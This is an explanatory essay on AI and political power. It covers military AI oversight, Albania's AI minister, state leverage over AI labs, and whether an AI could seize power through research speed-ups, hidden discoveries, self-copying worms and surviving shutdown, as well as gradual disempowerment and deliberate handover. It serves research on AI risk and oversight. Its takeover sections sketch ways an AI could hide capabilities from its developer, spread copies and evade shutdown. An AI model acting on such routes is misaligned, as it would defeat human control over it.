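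Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm whom O'Connor interviewed, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether a decision, human or machine, was right. The military may be unable to check. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that when the military was asked about a man killed in its February 2024 strikes on Iraq and Syria, it replied that it could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without a record of which strikes did, nobody can work out whether Maven makes such errors more or less common.

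### Albania's AI minister

Maven affects thousands of life-and-death decisions without holding any office, but an AI system in Albania has been given one. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed a system called Diella as a minister of state. He said that it would gradually take over decisions about public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella, which the government's technology agency built with Microsoft, had already been helping people obtain documents through the government's website. It addressed parliament through a video avatar of a woman in traditional dress, while the opposition protested that the appointment was unconstitutional.

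The decree that formed the government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he can overrule it. The agency's staff can also overrule it by changing the software, and parliament can bring down the whole government. It is much harder to establish whether any of them has overruled Diella on a tender. When it announced the appointment, the government didn't explain what human oversight there would be. Outsiders would need to know both what Diella recommended and what officials then did, and without that they can't tell a decision by Diella from one by Rama.

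Three months later, a court put the technology agency's director and her deputy under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The allegations concern the two officials and not Diella, but people who run the agency can also influence the software meant to keep tenders honest. Rama's plan has another drawback even if the software works perfectly, because replacing officials who could take bribes also removes people who could refuse a contract to a minister's friend.

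In October 2025, Rama announced a plan for 83 AI assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, that would follow debates and suggest replies. This plan matters more than Diella's title, because members who came to depend on the assistants would be holding the government to account with advice from a system that the government controls.

### How states can compel AI companies

States have far more means of coercion than AI systems or their makers do, which is the strongest reason to doubt that either will come to direct states. AI systems run in data centers on some country's land, using its electricity. Police can arrest the data centers' owners, courts can freeze the company's money, and soldiers can turn off the power. To escape this, an AI system would have to overpower every state that could reach its computers, or make each of them unwilling to act.

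Governments can also use the law to make companies cooperate. In the AI Futures Project's story, the president takes over rival companies' computers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 American law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. In 2026, the Trump administration put a different kind of pressure on Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using Claude for surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to a major American firm, according to Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*.

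The dispute also showed that a government's dependence on a company weakens its threats against that company. Claude was the first AI tool inside the government's classified networks, and Futurism reports that the military kept relying on it during the attack on Iran despite the label. The government could hurt Anthropic, but apparently couldn't do without its product at short notice. Another company gained more from the same war, because the military's use of its AI gave the government a reason to defend it in court. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) describes how the administration cited Grok's use in strikes on Iran when opponents of a data centre owned by Elon Musk went to court.

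In late 2026, the US government tried to get companies to accept more oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026), so the accord isn't only about superintelligence.

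The accord's commitments are voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law. The government could still punish it by canceling contracts or labeling it a security risk, but the president decides whether to do so. A president could overlook a lapse by a company whose help he wanted, and a later president could drop the accord altogether. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. Forethought thinks auditors would need extensive access to a model's internal workings and training data to find a hidden loyalty. An auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff would probably miss it.

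A state's power over AI companies helps only if the people in charge notice a problem, agree on it and are willing to act. The power can also be abused. A president who can force a company to accept auditors may also be able to force it to supply systems that obey only the president. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want limits on governments as well as companies. They recommend that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders to such systems pass through several officials, any of whom could refuse.

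## Whether one system could seize power and keep it

Rules that spread command among several officials protect a state only from someone who needs those officials. An AI system might get so far ahead of its rivals that it could do without the officials. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called a lead this large a decisive strategic advantage, meaning an advantage in technology or other resources that would let its holder dominate the world even if all its rivals joined forces.

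The most capable AI system in the world might still be unable to seize power and keep it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet during those years the Soviet Union brought eastern Europe under communist rule and built its own bomb. Being able to do terrible damage isn't enough either. A small state with a few dozen warheads could kill millions of people across its border, but it could not then govern the survivors, and it would probably not outlast the retaliation. An AI system that blacked out a continent would be in an even worse position, because the system itself needs electricity to run.

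Unlike a state, an AI system also has its own developer as an opponent. If a company uses its models to pull ahead of its competitors, the company holds the lead. The models would have a decisive advantage only if they could also defeat the company and any government that came to its aid.

### Two versions of the argument

The argument that an AI system could get this far has four premises:

1. AI systems speed up AI research, including the research that produces their successors.
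2. The speed-up gives one system, or a group of copies acting together, a large lead.
3. That system can turn its lead into force, or into control over the people and machines that already have force.
4. Its rivals, including its developer, cannot respond in time.

Bostrom thought that much depended on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence (ability far beyond the best humans at nearly every intellectual task). Competing projects are often some months apart, so if this step took days or weeks, the leading project would probably finish it before the next project started it. If it took years, several projects would go through it at the same time. He also thought that an AI system would be more likely than a government to use a decisive advantage. Human leaders hold back partly because they fear heavy losses and partly because they can't be sure their own side will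 follow them.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would defeat people through sheer ability, even though nobody can say how. They compare this to a game against the best chess program, where an ordinary player can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win. The comparison leaves out the starting position. Both sides in chess begin with the same pieces, while an AI system would start with no army, land or money. Even the strongest chess program would lose to a decent club player if it started with only a king and two pawns. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people understand the real world much less completely than the rules of chess, so a better mind could find strong moves that no person knew were possible.

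In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, more than the number of workers in the United States. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and look for a place to keep their computers out of other people's reach. Karnofsky says "we've got a civilization-level problem" if systems with human-like skills seek to disempower humanity and are about as numerous as people.

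Yudkowsky and Soares's argument assumes that one system gets far ahead in ability, so evidence about the speed of AI research matters most to it. Karnofsky's argument assumes that a great many copies keep running and work toward the same end, so it depends more on evidence about computers, electricity and whether the copies would keep cooperating.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

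The main public measurement behind this is a score that combines many benchmarks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) puts METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

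METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It had no decisive evidence for this share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. Models get better partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be doing so at more than double the old rate, and Cotra takes a range of two to three times. Finding methods requires both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that gives the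 two equal weight:

```
pace of new methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)
```

With the same computing power, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when researchers work faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to around ten. Anthropic's staff gave figures of up to 12 in informal polls, but METR put little weight on these because people had answered without much thought.

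*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed the same. A company whose researchers produce more ideas has good reason to give them more machines to test those ideas. Tadepalli's model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. Tripling the pace would then take more than seven times as much labour if computing power stayed fixed, but only three times as much if computing power also tripled. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

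This disagreement affects who could hold the lead. If the speed-up came almost entirely from clever AI systems, a group of them acting without permission might take most of it with them. If it also required a growing supply of machines, the group would need the owner's data centres, and the owner could notice large, unexplained use of them relatively easily. A government could also slow the process by limiting computing power for research, which Tadepalli's argument supports.

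The supply of computers may still slow AI research. In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (2026), the software developer Andrew O'Shei argues that faster researchers can write and debug a test in hours instead of days but still have to wait for computers, electricity and clean data to run it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems.

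OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found that AI helps more with some parts of AI research than others. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of the programming tasks involved in running models for users, and that OpenAI says humans are still central to the work. METR found that AI systems at Anthropic had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own. So far, research has sped up for teams of people who use AI, and a system that broke with its researchers would lose much of that speed.

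Cotra calculates that if the acceleration in AI research compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend a short trend, and most of METR's public evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Faster research is also not dangerous in itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

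### Whether the lead would grow

Faster research makes a lead larger only if rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose that a rival starts three months behind, and measure progress in months at the old pace. A year later, the gap looks like this:

| Who speeds up | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 months |
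| Both double their pace | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 15 | 15 months |

When everyone speeds up together, the leader has less time to use its advantage. But compounding would hurt the rival, because each advance would help the leader make the next one sooner. If research ran at eight times the old pace, a rival that stayed three months behind would be missing what used to be two years of progress.

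The public figures don't show any company pulling away from the others like this. Part of the change at Anthropic may be a recovery from a slow start, since the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's slower growth in earlier years could have pushed the estimate up.

However, published figures may leave out the best models. Mowshowitz argues that the acceleration is unmistakable only in data that include Anthropic's unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, whom he also quotes, adds that companies can run their models with about 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users. This is a rough guess, but if the difference is close to that large, a company can do much more than the public even with the same model.

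One such hidden advantage became public on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and have always been there. Both companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The findings don't affect the newer American standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers, which rely on different mathematics.

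Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, while a statement by three US agencies, including the NSA, had reported no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not reconcile the two. The article says that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

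So a valuable lead can stay secret, although outsiders can't tell for how long without the dates. But the announcement is also evidence against a single leader. Two competitors separately made similar discoveries in recent months, and they warned that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. They haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

People also knew about these discoveries because researchers were testing for them and reported what they found. For an AI system to hold such a lead by itself, it would have to make a discovery and hide it from its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop the models from helping develop new attacks. Those measures may work, but OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing before and during the attack on Hugging Face.

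### Turning a lead into control

A system that secretly broke widely used encryption could read private messages and impersonate people online. This would greatly increase its "power to" do things, but it would still be far from ruling anyone. Troops would move on a forged order only if their officers believed it. Banks can freeze suspicious transfers, and a ministry that distrusts its email can check messages in person.

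Using force requires physical equipment, which takes time to make. If a new type of drone takes one year to design and two years to produce in quantity, a system that designs it in an afternoon saves only a third of the time. It also needs a factory, raw materials and somewhere to test the drones, all of which people can see. A system could get around this by taking over existing weapons or gaining influence over those who command them. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that a superintelligence might find methods that need far less equipment than people expect. Nobody can rule this out, but it is the part of their argument with the least evidence, because people can't give examples of methods they don't yet expect.

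The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advises the government, examined an extreme version of this premise in its 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. The report asked whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers found that AI is currently unlikely to do so on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and gave it decision-making power and enough access to critical systems. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that they considered extinction possible but extremely difficult, with disease a greater threat than nuclear war or climate change.

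Much of the difficulty of causing human extinction comes from how many people there are and how widely they are spread. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, points out in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) that killing 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000 alive. According to the RAND report, a system would have to aim at extinction, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and keep running after the people who maintained it were gone.

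This is reassuring about extinction but much less so about takeover. A government can rule a country without killing its inhabitants, and an AI system seeking control would have to defeat only organised resistance. The 800,000 survivors would mean that an extinction plan had failed, but they might have no say in what happened afterwards. To hold power against the will of the people who maintain it, though, the system would still have to be able to keep running without them.

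Other AI systems may be a bigger obstacle than people to a system trying to seize power. If a second developer has a model nearly as capable as the first, defenders can use it to look for weaknesses the first could exploit and repair them, or to work out what the first is doing. The leading system would then have to overcome both human institutions and their AI systems. This protection fails if the second model also seeks power and cooperates with the first. It is weaker if all the leading models learned similar habits because they were trained in similar ways, since the defenders' model might then overlook the weaknesses the attacker exploits.

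Defenders also need time. Anthropic and OpenAI know what is wrong with the affected cryptography and employ plenty of people who can fix it. They have moved up their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and expect their critical systems to finish sooner. Hospitals and town councils will probably take much longer. Cutting off a known intruder can take minutes, so an AI system could have months or years to exploit a weakness in secret but very little time once people notice it. The premise that rivals cannot respond in time therefore depends less on how quickly the system thinks than on whether anyone knows what it is doing.

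### Surviving shutdown

After seizing power, a system would have to survive attempts to switch it off. This is hard for a system that runs in a single company's data centre, because staff there can stop it by cutting the electricity. Copies elsewhere would help it survive.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study led by researchers at the University of Toronto, tested a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, that used a language model to adapt to each machine it met. The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62%. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Individual copies often failed to break in, but the worm did not depend on any one copy,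 so those still running could keep trying until one succeeded.

The result is stronger evidence that such a worm could spread than that it could survive. The researchers built the network to be vulnerable, and they didn't design the worm to hide. Defenders can still stop it with ordinary measures, such as dividing up a network, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and fixing known flaws. The model was also small enough to run on one graphics processor. The most capable models need many processors working together, so a copy could run in far fewer places, and the owners of those places are more likely to monitor them closely.

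An AI system's independence is the degree to which it can keep running and growing without human labour or supplies. Copying itself does not make a system independent. A computer worm that infects a hospital, for example, uses the hospital's electricity, its internet connection and machines that its technicians repair. Spreading to a thousand hosts makes the infection hard for any one of them to end, but every copy still depends on what people supply and would eventually stop if those people all stopped working.

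### Chips, electricity and repair

How long a system could keep running depends on what it lacked. Electricity is the most urgent need. A data centre's backup generators typically have enough fuel for a day or two. After that, the data centre needs the grid, which depends on crews, fuel deliveries and spare parts. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last longer, but someone would still have to replace broken equipment.

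Computers also break down more often than people tend to think. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta trained a model on about 16,000 graphics processors. In one 54-day period, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, about once every three hours, and Meta traced roughly 78% of these stoppages to hardware. Software handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant intervention by staff. But while software can keep a run going after a processor fails, it can't physically replace the processor.

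A system's chips would last for years. If a tenth of them failed every year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years. In that time the system could keep its position but not expand it. Making new chips would be harder, because the most advanced ones require machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells commercially, and those machines contain parts from suppliers in many countries. A system that controlled a chip factory but not its suppliers could not keep producing chips.

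An AI system could seize power long before it could do without human workers. Human rulers depend on workers too, and they manage because most people keep going to work under governments they dislike. A system could pay technicians, threaten them or hide from them whom they were working for. Power station crews couldn't easily cut off a city's data centres without also cutting off its hospitals. But as long as the system relied on such people, they could refuse to work, or bargain by threatening to refuse. Robots able to mine, build and repair would remove that risk, though people would probably have to build the first few million.

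The number of AI copies doesn't solve the problem of physical work for Karnofsky's argument. Several hundred million AI workers could design a better power station in a morning, but they would need robots or human allies to build it. A plan that needs many human allies is easier to discover.

### Copies and successors

Karnofsky's argument also requires the copies to stay united, and having the same weights doesn't guarantee this. If each copy wants a high score on its own task, their goals conflict whenever only one can succeed. But copies that all want the same state of the world, such as a finished proof or a larger company, have no reason to care which of them brings it about.

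OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack cooperated well for several days, although each had its own task. They had little reason to conflict, because one agent's correct answer did not take away another's. Ruling a country involves constant choices about who gets scarce resources, and copies of one system that spent years on different work, with different memories, might come to disagree about those choices. People could also set copies against each other by retraining some of them, and the rest would then need a way to tell which ones had changed.

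A system that seized power with a lead of a few months would soon fall behind newer models unless it improved itself or controlled their development. Building a successor would expose it to the same danger its developers faced, because it would have to give a more capable system the goals it wanted and check that it had succeeded. It might manage this if it understood its own workings much better than people do. Otherwise, the successor could have different goals and be capable enough to achieve them.

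A cautious system might decide not to build a successor. It would then have to stop everyone else from building one, including developers in countries it didn't control. Faster research makes this more urgent, since a rival whose models improve twice as fast as before can close a given gap in half the time. A system with a decisive strategic advantage could shut down its rivals' data centres. One with a smaller lead would have to keep improving and accept the risk that its successor would replace it.

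## How humans could lose influence without any seizure

Humans could lose influence without any AI system having to overcome its developer, its rivals or the technicians it relies on. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe how firms, governments and individuals might replace people with AI systems, one ordinary decision at a time, because the systems are better or cheaper. They call the result gradual disempowerment, a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or deceived anyone, and every system did exactly what its user asked.

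### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, and offer two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The institutions also can't run without human labour and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to work. They suggest that this second reason may matter more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen an economy or a state that didn't need people.

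Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want to be paid, and customers can afford it because they earn wages themselves. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces), and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. If AI systems did most of the work, customers would earn little from wages, and firms would have less reason to make what those customers want.

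Governments' need for educated workers and motivated soldiers gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Countries that depend on oil revenue suggest what happens when that need weakens. Their governments can collect little tax, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can spend the oil money on keeping elites and the army loyal. Norway is a partial exception because it grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, but it was a democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. It therefore provides little evidence about a state that has stopped needing its people altogether.

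Culture has had a cruder safeguard. Ideas and customs needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could now carry ideas too. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that an idea could spread without human interest.

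### How replacement spreads

Suppose a furniture maker employs people to buy its timber. A competitor lets AI agents choose suppliers, set prices and hire staff without human approval, and sells the same table for 10% less. The furniture maker must then copy its competitor or lose customers. If most firms face this choice, those that keep people in charge will shrink, whatever their owners prefer.

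Employment rules add to the pressure to replace people with AI. Employers must pay people a minimum wage, provide safe conditions and make social security contributions, while few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. Expectations of automation can also reduce the supply of human workers. A student who thinks AI will soon do bookkeeping has little reason to learn it, and a few years later a firm that wants a human bookkeeper can't find one.

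All this assumes that AI systems work better without people than with them, which isn't yet generally true. Human expertise is still valuable in Anthropic's coding sessions. Competition protects people's jobs in work of that kind until the delay of waiting for a human outweighs the benefit of the human's corrections. In chess, for example, a person working with a program could beat a program alone for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, but the best programs now gain little from human help.

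A loss of influence in one part of society can weaken people's defences in the others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people could do the same to block laws that would protect human jobs. Attempts to protect people in one area can also leave them more dependent on another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every household an income, nobody goes hungry, but the government can cut off that income and households have little leverage to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because it protects people from the economy only for as long as the state acts in their interests. A state that no longer needs many soldiers or officials is also easier for a small group to capture in a coup.

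### Richer, with less say

People could become disempowered even while their lives improve. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth or grow richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. It distinguishes this from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

In a hypothetical example of relative loss of influence, people direct 95 units of yearly spending, growing by 3% a year, and AI systems direct 5 units, growing by 20% a year.

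| Year | Spending directed by people | Spending directed by AI systems | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| 10 | 128 | 31 | 80% |
| 20 | 172 | 192 | 47% |
| 30 | 231 | 1,187 | 16% |

After 20 years, people spend 81% more than they did at the start but direct less than half of total spending, down from four-fifths ten years earlier. Few of them would have noticed a problem in their own bank accounts. The timing depends heavily on the growth rates. If AI-directed spending grew by 10% a year instead, it would take about 45 years to overtake people's spending. Growth of 20% a year for three decades would increase AI-directed spending 237-fold, which shortages of electricity or chips might prevent.

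Relative disempowerment can become absolute when people need something whose supply is more or less fixed, such as land. With the same numbers, if people and AI systems each spent a tenth of their money on renting land, people would occupy 95% of it at the start, 47% after 20 years and 16% after 30, even though they paid more rent every year. Housing and food need land, and energy and raw materials could become scarce in a similar way, while films, medical advice and other things that AI systems produce cheaply might be abundant.

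But the table doesn't show who owns the money. An agent that buys a family's groceries from a list has little control over spending, because the family wrote the list and can change it. An agent that runs an investment fund, chooses which factories to build and reports to owners who don't follow its reasoning has real control. If people own the AI systems and can easily redirect them, most of the second column belongs in the first. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this control directly, by tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make. The usual statistic, labour's share of GDP, doesn't distinguish income that goes to human owners from spending that no human oversees.

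Prosperity can also hide a loss of influence over culture. The paper compares humans in such a future to Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whose cultures are in certain ways more vibrant than ever, with more elaborate art and a wider audience, but have little influence in the states around them. The comparison is flawed because settlers took Indigenous land largely by force and fraud, so that loss of influence was neither gradual nor unforced. It still shows that a culture can flourish while its members have little say over the society they live in.

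### Whether people would push back

Critics doubt that people would let any of this happen without resisting. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat technology as the cause of change and society as passive. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback loops that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow the process down. People organise, form parties and go on strike, and countries choose different paths. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people can decide whether to walk through.

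People also react to what they expect. If a bank's customers believe it is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Jedlička argues that beliefs about AI could have effects as large as AI itself. In Jedlička's terms, a "social singularity" is a sudden break in society caused by people anticipating very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives. Politicians have begun to respond to such expectations. In November 2026, Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God gave humanity dominion over the Earth, "not to robots, not to agents", according to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026).

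Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the question of whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that each institution people might use to defend themselves is under the same pressure as the one they are trying to fix. This explains why resistance would be hard but not why it would fail, so the criticism is fair on this point. The criticism is a reason to think gradual disempowerment is less likely, but it doesn't rule it out. The paper presents disempowerment as a risk and suggests ways to reduce it.

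Resistance could also come too late. In the table, a national strike in year 5 would stop most of the economy, while in year 30 it might go almost unnoticed. The social singularity is therefore more hopeful than it sounds, because people who react to what they expect AI to do may act while employers and governments still need them. But conflict can also speed up a technology. Jedlička notes that the success of the Manhattan Project led governments and businesses to spend far more on military science. Two countries that feared each other's AI might both hurry to hand more over to AI.

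### Voters, owners and AI advisers

People who lose their jobs to AI would still have the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies court them. A majority that disliked where things were going could vote to tax AI companies, require human judges or forbid AI agents to own property. But David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". Citizens who contribute nothing to the economy would have only activism left, and a democracy that kept meeting their demands might be at a disadvantage against other governments.

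The example of pensioners is less reassuring than it seems, because people who pay for pensions expect to draw one later, and an AI workforce would not. But Duvenaud's answer assumes that rivalry between states is severe enough to put generous ones at a disadvantage. A country several times richer than it is today could support its whole population on a small part of its income, and doing so might weaken it very little.

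Under present law AI systems can't own anything, so people will own the companies, the machines and the profits, and they can replace a system they dislike. The defenders reply that owners may not be willing to use that power. AI companies keep building systems that some of their own leaders consider dangerous, and explain that a competitor would do it if they didn't. An owner who insisted on human supervision would face the same problem as the furniture maker. Even where owners keep control, most people own very little, so a small number of rich people would hold the power and everyone else would be disempowered, even if AI systems had gained no power.

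A more optimistic reply is that well-aligned AI systems would warn people and speak for them. There are early signs of this in Britain, where citizens use AI to write objections and appeals against public authorities. This gives people who could never have afforded a lawyer something close to one. Farrell (2026), in *The downside of robot solutionism*, quotes *The Economist*'s worry that a flood of well-drafted complaints will overwhelm the state, and criticizes the magazine for meeting complex problems with even more complicated solutions. If officials used AI to answer the complaints, AI systems would be handling both sides of a dispute over a benefit claim that neither the claimant nor the official had read.

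Kulveit and colleagues maintain that aligning each system with its designers' intentions is not enough, because a society can drift even when every system in it does its job. An honest adviser might tell the furniture maker that dismissing its buyers will leave it dependent. The furniture maker could believe this and dismiss them anyway, because its competitor already has. A warning helps people who don't know what is happening much more than people who know but would fall behind if they acted alone. AI advisers would help more if they could get all the competing firms to accept the same limit at once. AI lawyers could represent people, but they add to people's influence only as long as courts can still compel the other side.

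### Handing over control on purpose

In a handover, people knowingly decide to let AI systems run their affairs. If everyone agreed to it, it would not be a takeover, though it could still disempower them. In gradual disempowerment, by contrast, people may agree to each replacement of humans by AI without anyone having agreed to the combined effect.

Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard handover as one of the better outcomes. The writer Scott Alexander describes several versions of it and, on Teslo's reading, favours one in which people become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. Others accept handover reluctantly. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence exists and that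 it was better than everyone dying.

The view's popularity is uncertain. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover. The estimate is one observer's impression, and Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before writing the essay.

Supporters of handing authority to AI argue from smaller cases. They say that people should drive less if self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, and that if AI systems can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let them decide will lead to deaths. Mills reported on 25 November 2026 that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive.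 In February he said that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay he suggested, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems decide how to distribute resources among people. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Self-driving cars are a poor model for AI in government. Statistics can show whether they are safer than human drivers because everyone agrees that crashes are bad. But people disagree about how much freedom to give up for security, or how much tax the rich should pay, so no record of results could show that an AI had answered these questions correctly.

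Leaders of other companies had been criticising the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that nobody should be okay with a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had spoken at Harvard in October about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Ball adapted the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), and stated that it gave his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's.

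Amodei responded on the day the Axios article appeared, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern, but thinks that letting it drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program is clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to Mills (2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

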